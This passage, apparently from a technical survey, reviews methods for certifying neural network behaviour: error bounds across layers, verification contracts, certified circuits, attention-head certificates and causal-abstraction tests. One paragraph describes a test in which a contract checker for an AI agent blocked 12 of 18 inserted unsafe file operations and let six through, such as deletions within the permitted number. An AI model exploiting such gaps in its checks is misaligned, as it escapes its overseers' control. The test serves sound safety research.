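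The MLP constants hold only within a ball of radius 1. Two points in such a ball are at most 2 apart, so the constants do not cover the observed difference of 2.13, let alone the edit. Andric computed the attention constants from the largest singular values of the weight matrices. For dot-product attention, such constants also hold only if the inputs are bounded.

A more basic problem is that the substitutes are copies. Andric stored each block's original weights in a new file format and ran them with a separate program, so the errors come only from numerical differences between the two programs. An untrained network would pass the same test, so the small errors aren't evidence of how TinyLlama works. A model built entirely from the stored blocks also matched the original's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) to within 0.00006, as expected from a copy. The certificates are still useful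 as a record that a second, simpler program reproduces the model's computation from unaltered files.

Andric concedes most of this. The paper describes the certificates as empirical summaries that don't cover unseen inputs, and treats the Lipschitz property as an assumption. It also reports that the weights are copies, that the bound is many orders of magnitude too large, and that the new format doesn't by itself make the weights understandable.

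### What a norm leaves out

The composition theorem passes only the length of the error from block to block. Like the product bound, it must therefore assume that the error points in the worst direction at every block. It also adds the lengths of the inherited and new errors, although the errors themselves may partly cancel.

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, measured how much a bound loses at a single stage. They split an image classifier into a front and a back part, compressed the activations between them into a few "concepts", and reconstructed the activations from these concepts. The back part then computed its prediction from the reconstruction. This is the composition theorem with one replaced stage:

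output error ≤ L · reconstruction error,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the back part and both errors are root-mean-square averages over images.

The experiments covered five methods of finding concepts on ResNet-50, with 5, 25 or 50 concepts. The back part of the network is linear at both split points, so L could be computed exactly. All the slack in the bound therefore comes from using only the error's length and ignoring its direction.

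With the split just before the final weight matrix, the true output error was about 26% of the bound, because the reconstruction errors were spread over many directions that the matrix stretches less than its maximum. With an earlier split, the activations form a grid of 49 image positions, which the network averages before applying the matrix. Errors at different positions partly cancelled, so the averaged error was about 38% of its worst case. Multiplying 0.26 by 0.38 gives about 10%, the observed ratio of true error to bound for the earlier split. If the errors at the 49 positions had been unrelated, the averaged error would have been only 1/√49, or 14%, of its worst case.

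Losing a factor of four is modest at one stage, but a bound that lost that much at each of the 21 interfaces between TinyLlama's blocks would be too large by a factor of 4²¹, or about 4 × 10¹², even with exact Lipschitz constants.

The experiment also shows that an explanation can be poor even when its bound is fairly tight. With linear decoders, the reconstruction changed the score of the predicted class by about 6 on average, so the concepts left out much of what the classifier used.

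The paper also bounds the difference between the sum of the concepts' separate contributions and the prediction. For linear decoders, the contributions add up to the reconstructed prediction exactly, apart from rounding. For a nonlinear decoder, the bound multiplies the largest curvature by a measure of the activations' size. It came to between 1,700 and 2,800, while the actual errors were between about 4 and 8. Kůr and colleagues estimated the largest curvature from samples, which can only underestimate this maximum, so the rigorous bound would be at least as loose.

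### Passing a matrix between layers

A layer-by-layer certificate can account for direction if it carries a matrix from one layer to the next instead of a number. In the earlier example, two linear layers undo each other, so the true constant is 1, but the product bound is 100. The first layer maps input changes of length at most 1 to an ellipse with half-axes of 10 and 0.1. The product bound replaces this ellipse with a circle of radius 10. A matrix can describe the ellipse itself, which the second layer maps back to a circle of radius 1, giving the exact constant.

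Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, extend this idea to networks with nonlinear layers. Their "messenger matrix" M describes an ellipsoid that contains every possible change Δz in a layer's activations when the input changes by Δx:

Δzᵀ M Δz ≤ ‖Δx‖².

The output of the next weight matrix, W, changes by at most √σ · ‖Δx‖, where σ is the largest singular value of W M⁻¹ Wᵀ. In the example, M⁻¹ is diagonal with entries 100 and 0.01, and W is diagonal with entries 0.1 and 10. W M⁻¹ Wᵀ is then the identity matrix, so σ = 1 and the output changes by at most ‖Δx‖.

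The diagonal of W M⁻¹ Wᵀ also gives a range for each unit's input over the region of interest. The method uses these ranges to find ReLUs that cannot switch within the region, then uses this information to compute the next messenger matrix. The procedure splits a problem like LipSDP's into one small problem per layer, so computing time grows in proportion to depth. For very small regions, the bounds came close to the exact steepness at the centre.

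The method covers plain feedforward networks. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* builds on *ECLipsE* (2024), which computes only global bounds and leaves residual networks to future work. Transformers use both skip connections and attention. For these, the next section describes sets that preserve correlations between activations.

### Assume-guarantee contracts

Neighbouring parts of a network can also exchange a more general statement, called a contract. In assume-guarantee reasoning, a long-established technique for verifying software, each part has a contract of the form "if the input satisfies this assumption, the output satisfies this guarantee". To prove that a network consisting of N₁ followed by N₂ meets a guarantee G under an assumption A, one chooses an intermediate condition I and proves two contracts:

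- If the input satisfies A, the output of N₁ satisfies I.
- If the input of N₂ satisfies I, its output satisfies G.

The rule itself adds no imprecision, because if I describes exactly the activations that N₁ can produce, the second contract holds whenever the property of the whole network does. The composition theorem is the special case where each condition requires the activation to lie within distance dᵢ of the original network's activation.

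Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, automate the choice of I. Their tool, CoVeNN, uses boxes, which give a range for each activation at the cut. In the paper's example, the cut has two activations:

1. A verifier computes ranges that are certain to be correct, −5 to 5 and −10 to 10. They are too wide to prove the second contract.
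2. A search for extreme activations finds only −2 to 2 and −4 to 4. These ranges may be too narrow, because the search can miss extremes.
3. The tool proposes ranges in between, −3 to 3 and −5 to 5. The verifier cannot prove them, but the attempt yields correct ranges of −4 to 4 and −7 to 7.
4. With these ranges, the second contract holds and the proof is complete.

CoVeNN proved 95 of 140 robustness properties of image networks when it used NeuralSAT to verify the parts of each network, and 59 when it used α,β-CROWN. On their own, NeuralSAT proved 14 and α,β-CROWN proved 11, because they ran out of memory or time on most of the networks. CoVeNN's advantage therefore comes from using less memory rather than from tighter bounds.

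A box doesn't capture relations between activations, so each cut can reduce precision. CoVeNN therefore makes as few cuts as it can, preferably at points where few activations cross. It cut the deepest network, which has 110 layers, into three parts and proved 13 of the network's 20 properties. That network has about 700,000 parameters, far fewer than a language model.

Contracts can also connect a network to the machine it controls. The safety proof then has two parts, showing that the machine is safe if the network satisfies a condition A, and that the network satisfies A. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposed this approach and named finding a suitable condition as the main challenge. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) uses a specification language called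 Vehicle to state A once for both parts. A neural network verifier checks that the network satisfies A, and a theorem prover checks that the machine is safe if it does.

However, an output can have the form a contract requires and still be wrong. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a system that converts its perception network's detections into a symbolic description of the scene. An error in this conversion can produce a well-formed description that invalidates all later reasoning.

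### Pipelines around a language model

Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, leaves the language model itself unverified and certifies the steps around it, such as retrieving documents and checking proposed actions. Each step has a gain gᵢ, which is a Lipschitz constant, and a margin mᵢ, which is how far its input can move without changing its decision. The pipeline's result stays the same for every input change smaller than

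B = min over i of mᵢ / (g₁ ⋯ gᵢ₋₁).

A step with a discrete result, such as a list of retrieved documents, has a gain of 0 within its margin, because a small enough change in its input does not change the result. The steps after it receive an unchanged input, so the accumulated error returns to zero. In Koomullil's illustrative seven-step pipeline, the second step has a discrete result, and B equals the margin of the first step, 0.12. A transformer's activations are continuous, so the error does not reset in this way between its blocks. Koomullil has proved the two-step case in Lean, but not yet the case for longer pipelines.

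The error returns to zero only if the change stays within the margin of the discrete step, and in practice it often doesn't. In a test on paragraphs from the question-answering dataset HotpotQA, rewording a paragraph without changing its meaning altered the retrieval results in 63% of cases for one embedding model and 73% for another. The certificate's bound on how far the embedding moves predicted these changes poorly, with F1 scores of about 0.15 and 0.14 out of 1. Koomullil therefore recommends pairing the bound with a separate predictor.

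For AI agents, the paper uses contracts with yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a file is in a permitted folder. A chain of such contracts accumulates no error, but it protects only against what the conditions mention. Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe file operations into an agent's actions, and the checker blocked 12. Of the other six, five were deletions within the permitted number, and one moved a recently changed file, an action no condition prohibited.

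### Composing explanations

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) apply composition to explanations of a network's parts. They require each component to be reconstructible from its explanation with an error of at most ε, and argue that this "necessarily recovers global behaviour upon composition". This is true for ε = 0, but for larger ε the total error depends on how much later components amplify the errors of earlier ones, and the paper gives no bound on this amplification. In the earlier example with 22 blocks and constants of 2, every component meets the requirement with ε = 0.01, but the composition theorem guarantees only that the total error is below 42,000.

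The framework, which the paper does not test experimentally, also addresses the problem of copied weights. Gauderis and colleagues prefer whichever sufficiently accurate explanation takes the fewest bits to describe. A copy of the weights takes as many bits as the original, so BlockCert's substitutes are no simpler by this measure. Simpler substitutes would probably have larger errors, which the composition theorem would multiply by the same enormous constants.

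## Certificates about circuits and attention heads

A circuit is a simpler substitute for a network. It keeps some components, such as neurons or attention heads, and patches the rest by fixing their activations at zero, at an average, or at values from another input. Researchers usually judge a circuit by comparing its output with the network's on a sample of inputs. A verifier can make the same comparison for every input in a region. It compares the final outputs directly, so it avoids multiplying error bounds from layer to layer, but it has to analyse the whole network at once.

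### Comparing a circuit with the whole network

Hadad and colleagues place a copy of the circuit beside the full network and give both the same input. Together they form one larger network, so an ordinary verifier can check that the two outputs never differ by more than a tolerance δ for any input in a given region. A circuit that passes is called input-robust on that region.

For example, a circuit for the ramp f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) might keep only the first unit and patch the second to zero. At x = 0.5, the circuit and the ramp both give 0.5. For x between 0 and 1.5, they differ by ReLU(x − 1), which is at most 0.5, so the circuit is input-robust there with δ = 0.5. At x = 3, the circuit is wrong by 2. Even in this small case, analysing the two networks together gives a tighter bound than analysing them separately. Between 0 and 1.5, the circuit's output ranges from 0 to 1.5 and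 the ramp's from 0 to 1, so the separate ranges only show that the difference is at most 1.5.

Patching with zeros is somewhat arbitrary, because the network may never produce those activations. Hadad and colleagues therefore define a second property, patching robustness. The circuit runs on a fixed input x, while the components outside it take the activations that the full network produces on another input z. The circuit's output must stay within δ of the full network's output on x for every z in a region. The verifier again receives two networks side by side, but they now have separate inputs, and added connections copy the patched activations from the full network to the circuit.

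### Four grades of minimality

The full network is always faithful to itself, so a circuit is only informative if it leaves something out. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality, which they illustrate with six components that read two bits, x₁ and x₂:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ = x₂ XOR x₂ = 0

The network outputs the XOR of all six components, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Most terms cancel, so the output is always x₂. A circuit counts as faithful here if the XOR of its components is x₂ for all inputs.

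| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks it | v₁, v₆ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The circuit v₁, v₂, v₃ is not subset-minimal, because v₂ and v₃ cancel and can be removed together. The paper's example of a quasi-minimal circuit, v₁ to v₅, is also locally minimal, so the table uses v₁ and v₆ to distinguish quasi-minimality from local minimality.

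The usual way to find a circuit is a greedy search, which starts with the full network, considers each component once, and removes it if the remaining circuit is still faithful. In the example, this search removes only v₆ and keeps the other five components, whatever order it considers them in, although v₁ alone would be faithful. Repeating the search until it removes nothing more guarantees local minimality, but the number of verifier queries can grow with the square of the number of components.

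Greedy search does reach a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Suppose the search returns a circuit C, but some smaller circuit C′ inside it is also faithful. Then some component c is in C but not in C′. The search kept c because removing it left an unfaithful circuit. But that circuit contained all of C′, so monotonicity implies it was faithful, which is a contradiction. Faithfulness is not monotonic in the XOR example, since v₁ alone is faithful but v₁ and v₂ together are not.

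Hadad and colleagues prove that faithfulness is monotonic for circuits that must be both input-robust and patching-robust, under two conditions. The region that supplies the patches must contain the input region, and any combination of activations taken from two inputs must also occur on some single input. The second condition is very restrictive. In a layered network, the first layer's activations determine the second layer's, so the first layer's activations on one input can't generally occur together with the second layer's on another unless the second layer is constant over the region. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the layered networks in the experiments, though faithfulness may still be monotonic in them.

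Monotonicity would also give a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. A blocking set is a set of components whose removal from the full network breaks faithfulness. Under monotonicity, every faithful circuit would contain at least one member of each blocking set, so the smallest collection that does so would be a cardinally minimal circuit. Listing all blocking sets is impractical, but those with up to three members are enough to give a lower bound. On 50 MNIST images, no circuit from the greedy search was smaller than this bound, and some matched it.

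### What the certified circuits show

The main experiments compare two versions of the greedy search. One tests faithfulness on three images of the same class, and the other uses α,β-CROWN to test it on small regions around those images. The table gives average circuit sizes for input robustness. GTSRB is a set of traffic signs, and TaxiNet estimates an aircraft's position on a runway.

| Network | Components | Size, sampled | Size, certified | Sampled circuits faithful over the region | Time per certified circuit |
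|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 min |
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 min |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 min |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 min |

The sampled search took less than half a second per circuit, but its circuits usually failed somewhere in the region. All the certified circuits held throughout the region, because the certified search removes a component only after the verifier has proved that the rest is faithful. The four networks are tiny, all with fewer than 300,000 parameters, judging by their layer sizes. The paper gives 31 neurons for the MNIST network in one place, but its layers of 13, 11 and 10 add up to 34.

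The percentages are low partly because the greedy search keeps removing components as long as the error on the three images stays within δ. The final circuit often has little tolerance left, so a slight change to an image can push the error over the limit. A sampled search with a somewhat stricter tolerance might have done much better. The percentages also depend on the test. The standard test for classifiers compares only the correct class's score, so a certified circuit could predict a different class from the network's. When Hadad and colleagues instead required the winning class to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled MNIST circuits held over the whole region.

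The certificates also become less informative as the region grows. When each MNIST pixel could change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, the certified circuits averaged 28.8 of the 34 neurons. For TaxiNet, doubling the permitted change from 0.005 to 0.01 raised the average to 7.9 of 8 filters. Some of these components may be unnecessary, because the search also keeps a component if the verifier runs out of time.

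Patching robustness, by contrast, is too easy to satisfy over a small region. The patches come from images almost identical to the original, so the components outside the circuit keep nearly their normal activations, and a small circuit does not show that those components are unimportant. If the circuit is empty, every activation comes from the nearby image z and the output is f(z), so the empty circuit is patching-robust whenever the network's own output changes by at most δ over the region. In one run, the search for blocking sets returned an empty circuit, which Hadad and colleagues excluded as vacuous. Certified MNIST circuits averaged 11.3 neurons when the patches came from images within 0.005 per pixel and 23.2 when they came from images within 0.05.

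### Circuits that survive changes to the examples

A circuit can also depend on which examples researchers use to find it. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) address this in *Certified Circuits* by applying randomized smoothing to the set of examples instead of to an image. They delete each example with probability 0.6, run an existing search method on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. They include a component in the circuit if more than 95% of the runs select it, with a statistical margin for the limited number of runs, and leave out components on which the runs disagree. The method doesn't depend on the network's internals, so it scales to ResNet-101 and GPT-2 Small.

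The guarantee concerns edits to the set, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. With deletion probability p and threshold τ, it covers up to

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p

edits, rounded down. The reasoning behind this formula is short. With probability pʳ, the random deletions remove all r edited examples, and the two sets then look the same to the search. The edits can therefore change the share of runs that select a component by at most 1 − pʳ. If the share was above τ, it stays above one half as long as pʳ is at least 1.5 − τ. For p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the formula gives 1.17, so the certificate covers a single edit. Larger sets of examples allow higher deletion rates, and Anani and colleagues report radii of up to 59.

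However, a component must be selected in 95% of runs to be in the circuit, so keeping a majority does not guarantee that it stays there. Suppose that the search selects a component unless the examples include one particular photograph. Without the photograph, every run selects the component. With the photograph added, only the 60% of runs that delete it still select the component, which keeps its majority but drops out of the circuit. The paper's theorem, which states that the circuit itself remains unchanged, is therefore too strong, and only the majority is guaranteed.

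This guarantee also doesn't establish whether the circuit computes what the network computes. On ImageNet, Anani and colleagues measure how often a circuit for one class correctly labels images of that class. Their certified circuits scored 95%, ordinary ones 83%, and the full ResNet-101 only 78%. A circuit that labelled everything "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles, so a high score isn't evidence of faithfulness. On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, the circuits scored 94% and the full network 7%, so they give very different answers. More usefully, the method removes unstable components without lowering the measured score. On three GPT-2 tasks, the certified circuits had 38–75% fewer connections than ordinary ones and the same 100% accuracy.

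### Following attention through a region

Zhang and colleagues certify a single attention head instead of a circuit. They ask whether three properties hold for every small change to the prompt's embeddings:

- The same token receives the most attention.
- A chosen group of tokens receives at least a certain share of the attention.
- The entropy of the attention weights stays within a certain range.

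Attention is hard to bound because each score multiplies a query by a key, and both depend on the same input. Take an input x between 0.9 and 1.1, with query x and key 2 − x. Separate intervals allow their product to be anywhere from 0.81 to 1.21. If we write x = 1 + 0.1α, with α between −1 and 1, the product is

(1 + 0.1α)(1 − 0.1α) = 1 − 0.01α²,

which always lies between 0.99 and 1. A polynomial zonotope is a set described in this way, with every activation written as a polynomial in shared variables between −1 and 1. Additions and multiplications are exact, while steps such as softmax and normalization add error terms. Each multiplication also creates many new terms, so the method merges the smaller ones into an error term to keep the computation manageable.

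The constrained version, which Zhang and colleagues use, can also include equations that the variables must satisfy, in particular that the attention weights sum to 1. In the paper's example, the weights of three tokens lie in the ranges 0.5–0.7, 0.3–0.5 and 0.2–0.4. The ranges alone allow the first two weights to both be 0.5, so they don't guarantee that the first token has the largest weight. But the lower limits add up to 1, so weights that sum to 1 must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first token leads by 0.2.

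The constraint that the weights sum to 1 also tightens the bounds on the other two properties. If all other tokens together can receive at most 0.6 of the attention, a chosen token must receive at least 0.4, even if its own range starts at 0.3. For entropy, the method searches for the most concentrated and the most even weights that fit the ranges and satisfy this constraint.

Certifying which token receives the most attention doesn't require the attention weights. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so it is enough to show that every other token's score minus the top token's is negative throughout the region. In the first layer, this difference is a quadratic polynomial, plus an error term in models like GPT-2 that normalize before attention. Adding up the largest possible value of each term gives an upper bound on the difference without any search.

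### Two heads with the same published role

In a 2023 paper that mapped GPT-2 Small's circuit for indirect object identification, Kevin Wang and colleagues classified heads 1 and 10 of the first layer as duplicate-token heads. When a name is repeated, such a head attends from the second occurrence to the first. Zhang and colleagues tested both heads on 60 prompts with a repeated name. The table gives the share of prompts for which they could certify that the most-attended token stays the same when every embedding entry may change by up to ε.

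| Head | Expected attention on the unchanged prompt | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 of 60 | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| 1 | 36 of 60 | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |

The two heads clearly differ, so the certificates are evidence against treating them as interchangeable. Ordinary inspection would also have raised doubts about head 1, because it had already failed to attend to the expected token on 24 of the unchanged prompts. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe the difference as invisible when inspecting single inputs.

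A missing certificate doesn't prove that the attention changes, since the bound might be too loose. The bound is probably fairly tight in this layer. Across all heads, on a separate set of inputs, the method certified 70.2% of cases at ε = 0.001, and attacks failed to change the most-attended token in 72.7%.

As with the paper's next-token certificates, these regions are probably too small to contain any text except the original prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that the two closest token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a model with 4.4 million parameters, differ by 0.030 in their most different entry, which is 60 times a change of 0.0005. This is only a rough guide, because they didn't measure the distances in GPT-2. The certificates can correct a claim about how firmly a head attends to a token, but they don't show what the head does on another sentence.

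Attention can also be stable without being useful. Heads 3 and 4, which are not the published duplicate-token heads, kept their most-attended token on all 60 prompts at ε = 0.001. In a toy transformer with 1,218 parameters and two heads per layer, the model could do without the head with the more stable attention, because the task required attention to follow a marked token. Zhang and colleagues trained this model from 20 random starting points. Accuracy under attack averaged 84.5% after they removed the more stable head and 78.5% after they removed the head with the smaller gradient.

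### Deeper layers and sampled error terms

The results for the two heads rest on closed-form bounds, but those for later layers rest on an estimated bound. To get results for a later layer, Zhang and colleagues approximate all the preceding layers by a linear function around the original prompt. They then need a bound on the approximation error over the whole region, which they estimate from the gradients at 30 sampled points and multiply by a safety factor.

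Zhang and colleagues settled on a factor of 2 for the next-token certificates only after attacks had found counterexamples to two certificates that used a factor of 1.5. In a small four-layer transformer, a closed-form bound on the linearization error was between 75 and 2,000 times the sampled estimate. The true error could lie anywhere between the two values, so this gap is not evidence that the estimate is safe, although Zhang and colleagues interpret it that way.

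Even with the sampled term, the method certifies fewer cases in deeper layers. At ε = 0.001, it certified the most-attended token in 47.9% of cases in GPT-2's second layer, where attacks failed in 78.1%, and in 27.1% of cases in the third layer, where attacks failed in 62.5%. In the second layer of GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters, each sample took about 45 minutes.

Some of the first-layer results also contradict each other. At ε = 0.005, the method certified the share of attention on the chosen token in 85.4% of cases, but attacks left it intact in only 44.8%. A correct certificate rules out a successful attack, so the first figure can't exceed the second if both measure the same property on the same inputs. The certified entropy ranges were likewise slightly narrower than the ranges the attacks produced. Until someone explains these discrepancies, the GPT-2 certificates for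 attention share and entropy are unreliable. The first-layer results for the most-attended token don't have this problem.

Zhang and colleagues also tried regions that contain other sentences. For BERT-tiny, they built each region to contain five paraphrases with the same number of tokens, which meant it also contained many mixtures that correspond to no sentence. These regions were up to 3,500 times as wide as the usual ones. Across three sets of paraphrases, they could still certify the most-attended token in 43–57% of cases for one first-layer head and 0–57% for the other. The usual small regions had shown no difference between the two heads.

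## Claims that a network implements an algorithm

A certified circuit establishes which components are enough to reproduce a network's output, but not what those components compute. Researchers often want to claim more, for example that a network adds two numbers by summing the digits and carrying a one. Causal abstraction is a widely used formal definition of what such claims mean.

Philosophers faced this problem earlier, when they asked what it takes for a brain to run an algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes an early answer that required only a mapping from the system's states to the algorithm's states under which the transitions match. Because of a series of "triviality arguments", many philosophers concluded that this requirement was too easy to satisfy. Causal abstraction is stricter because it also requires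 the network and the algorithm to respond in the same way to interventions.

### Interchange interventions

Suppose that a network adds three whole numbers. Its hidden layer computes h₁ = x + y and h₂ = z, and its output is h₁ + h₂. The proposed algorithm first computes s = x + y and then outputs s + z. A test of this proposal uses a base input, say (1, 2, 3), and a source input, say (4, 5, 7):

1. Run the algorithm on the base input, but give s its value from the source input, 9. The output is 9 + 3 = 12.
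2. Run the network on the base input, but give h₁ its value from the source input. The output is also 12.

This is an interchange intervention, which in a network is the same as activation patching. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the two outputs agree for every pair of inputs. In practice, researchers test a sample of pairs and report the share for which the outputs agree, called the interchange-intervention accuracy.

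A rival algorithm computes t = y + z and then outputs x + t. With t set to its value on the source input, it outputs 1 + 12 = 13. In the network, swapping h₁ gives 12, swapping h₂ gives 10 and swapping both gives 16. None of these is 13, so the test rejects the rival at this layer when each variable must occupy its own neurons, even though the two algorithms always output the same sum.

Real networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers apply an invertible function φ, the alignment map, to a layer's activations. They swap some coordinates of the result, then apply φ⁻¹ to recover ordinary activations. The usual method, distributed alignment search, trains a rotation φ by gradient descent to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's.

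Even if we only allow rotations when matching a network's activations to an algorithm's variables, the network can fit more than one algorithm. Suppose a network's hidden layer copies (x, y, z) and its output adds all three at once. One rotation turns these activations into (x + y)/√2, (y − x)/√2 and z. Replacing the first coordinate with its value from another input, (x′, y′, z′), changes the output to x′ + y′ + z, which matches an algorithm that computes x + y and then adds z. Another rotation isolates y + z, and replacing that coordinate gives x + y′ + z′, which matches an algorithm that computes y + z and then adds x. The network passes both tests, although it computes neither partial sum as a separate step.

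### Why unrestricted maps make the claim vacuous

The definition of causal abstraction does not require φ to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, a network can be aligned with any algorithm for its task. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
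- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons for the algorithm's variables, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task, so it agrees with the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

The proof constructs a map φ that contains the required answers. Consider the network that copies (x, y, z), together with an absurd algorithm. The algorithm records whether x is even, adds the three numbers, and outputs 0 if the record does not match x. Without interventions the record always matches, so the algorithm adds correctly. But if the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the record comes from (4, 5, 7), the algorithm outputs 0. The proof makes the network do the same:

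1. Let φ turn each activation vector that occurs into a list of code numbers, each of which identifies the whole input by itself. There are enough real numbers for this because the inputs are countable.
2. Swapping one code number produces a mixed list, which identifies both the base and the source. It therefore determines the algorithm's output, here 0. No ordinary input produces this list, so φ⁻¹ can still send it anywhere.
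3. Let φ⁻¹ send it to an unused activation vector that leads to the right output, such as (½, −½, 0), which adds up to 0. There are infinitely many such vectors, so every mixed list can have its own.

Every intervention now produces the result the algorithm specifies, but no part of the network computes whether x is even. For algorithms with several steps, the proof repeats the construction layer by layer.

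The second assumption is essential. In the network with h₁ = x + y and h₂ = z, the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) have the same activations, but y + z is 5 for one and 4 for the other, so no map can align the rival algorithm with that layer. Transformers satisfy the assumption almost surely in exact arithmetic, by the injectivity theorem discussed earlier. On a real computer, a 16-bit coordinate has at most 65,536 values, so it can distinguish at most that many inputs. The theorem therefore shows that the definition is too permissive, but not that anyone could train such a map.

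### Aligning random networks

Sutter and colleagues tested this by training reversible neural networks as alignment maps. One task was indirect object identification, the name-completion task from the subspace-patching experiments. The algorithm's one intermediate variable records whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and the algorithm then outputs the other name.

With these flexible maps, randomly initialized Pythia models of all four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%. A random model cannot do the task, so this result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map aligned it with the algorithm almost perfectly throughout. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's performance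 much more closely.

Another experiment used small networks, each trained to use one of two known algorithms. The task was to compute "(a and b) or (b and c)", where a, b and c each state that two input vectors are equal. The first algorithm computes "a and b" and "b and c" separately, while the second computes b and "a or c". With linear maps, the first algorithm got a nearly perfect score on a network trained to use it, and the second scored about 75%. On a network trained to use the second, the first scored about 65%. With flexible maps, the difference almost disappeared in both cases, so the test no longer identified which algorithm the network had learned.

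Training does not always find a suitable map. In a task about whether pairs of vectors are equal, one proposed algorithm copies the first vector into its intermediate variable. Its score stayed near 50%, about chance, even with flexible maps. The researchers attribute this to maps that were too small, because the activations seem to identify the first vector.

### Allowing only linear maps

One remedy is to allow only linear maps, which worked well in the experiment with known answers. This assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that a network encodes each variable in a linear subspace of its activations. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence against it, including a 2024 finding that recurrent networks store sequences nonlinearly. If a network encodes a variable nonlinearly, a linear test may reject an algorithm that the network uses. Allowing nonlinear maps can avoid this error, but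 it can also make the test accept every algorithm. Sutter and colleagues call this the "non-linear representation dilemma" in their paper's title.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also accept wrong algorithms. Suppose that a network has two relevant activations, a and b. The network never uses a, which is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones. It writes "are" if b is positive and "is" if b is negative, and b = −1 for every singular subject.

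"The man next to the counter" has activations (a, b) = (−1, −1). The linear map φ(a, b) = (a, b − a) turns them into (−1, 0). Replacing the first coordinate with its value from a sentence about a woman gives (1, 0), which φ⁻¹ turns into (1, 1). Because b is now positive, the network outputs "are", as if the subject's gender determined whether the verb is plural.

The 2026 paper calls such a combination a parasite feature. It proves that an invertible linear map can create one whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output, even if the network never connects the two. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations. The mechanism generalizes the subspace-patching illusion and doesn't require either direction to be dormant or in a null space.

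The team found the gender-to-verb feature in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, using a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates. The same kind of map seemed to locate a "carry the one" variable in Llama-3.1-8B, where rotations alone had failed. But when the team removed those two dimensions, the model's accuracy on two-digit additions fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. The model therefore hardly needs the two dimensions, although networks can sometimes compensate for a removed component.

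We can also check where ordinary inputs lie before any intervention. For genuine subject-verb agreement, singular and plural sentences lie in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the gender feature, masculine and feminine sentences both lie where the network's output stays the same, and only the intervention moves them into a region where the verb changes.

### Complexity, new inputs and random controls

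One could penalize complex maps instead of banning nonlinear ones. This assumes that a network's real encodings are simpler than spurious ones. The Pythia results give this assumption some support, since maps with only one or two layers also became sufficient as the 410-million-parameter model trained. But there is no agreed way to weigh accuracy against complexity, and earlier research on probes never settled the question either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of an explanation's simplicity, which can rank explanations differently: the number of entities it posits, its description length, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. With compact proofs, the subject of the next section, an explanation instead scores better if it makes a proof shorter or its bound tighter.

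Testing on new inputs is more promising, because a map that memorized answers should fail on them. This assumes that the network encodes the variable the same way for new inputs as for the map's training inputs. In the main Pythia experiments, the training and test sentences were different but shared names. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for the 410-million-parameter model, they found no alignment for the random version. The trained version still aligned perfectly with flexible maps and fairly well with linear ones. This contrast between the two versions is more informative than the failure to generalize, which is all the paper's main text mentions. The contrast suggests that flexible maps can detect something that training produced, though the evidence comes from one layer and one task.

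Geiger and colleagues also argue that the question of which maps to allow is best studied in connection with generalization and prediction. However, testing on new inputs does not expose parasite features, because the direction that separates men from women works for new sentences too. *Parasite Features* measured its results on held-out examples.

Another safeguard is to apply the same method to a network with random weights, which presumably does not implement the algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this control for interpretability research in general. In the paper's example, a probe predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from the activations of a randomly initialized BERT. Comparing trained networks with random ones eliminated some false discoveries from probing and made other effects much smaller.

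Sparse autoencoders need the same control. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that they find apparently interpretable features in random transformers, with automated scores similar to those for trained transformers. A good automated score is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects anything the model has learned.

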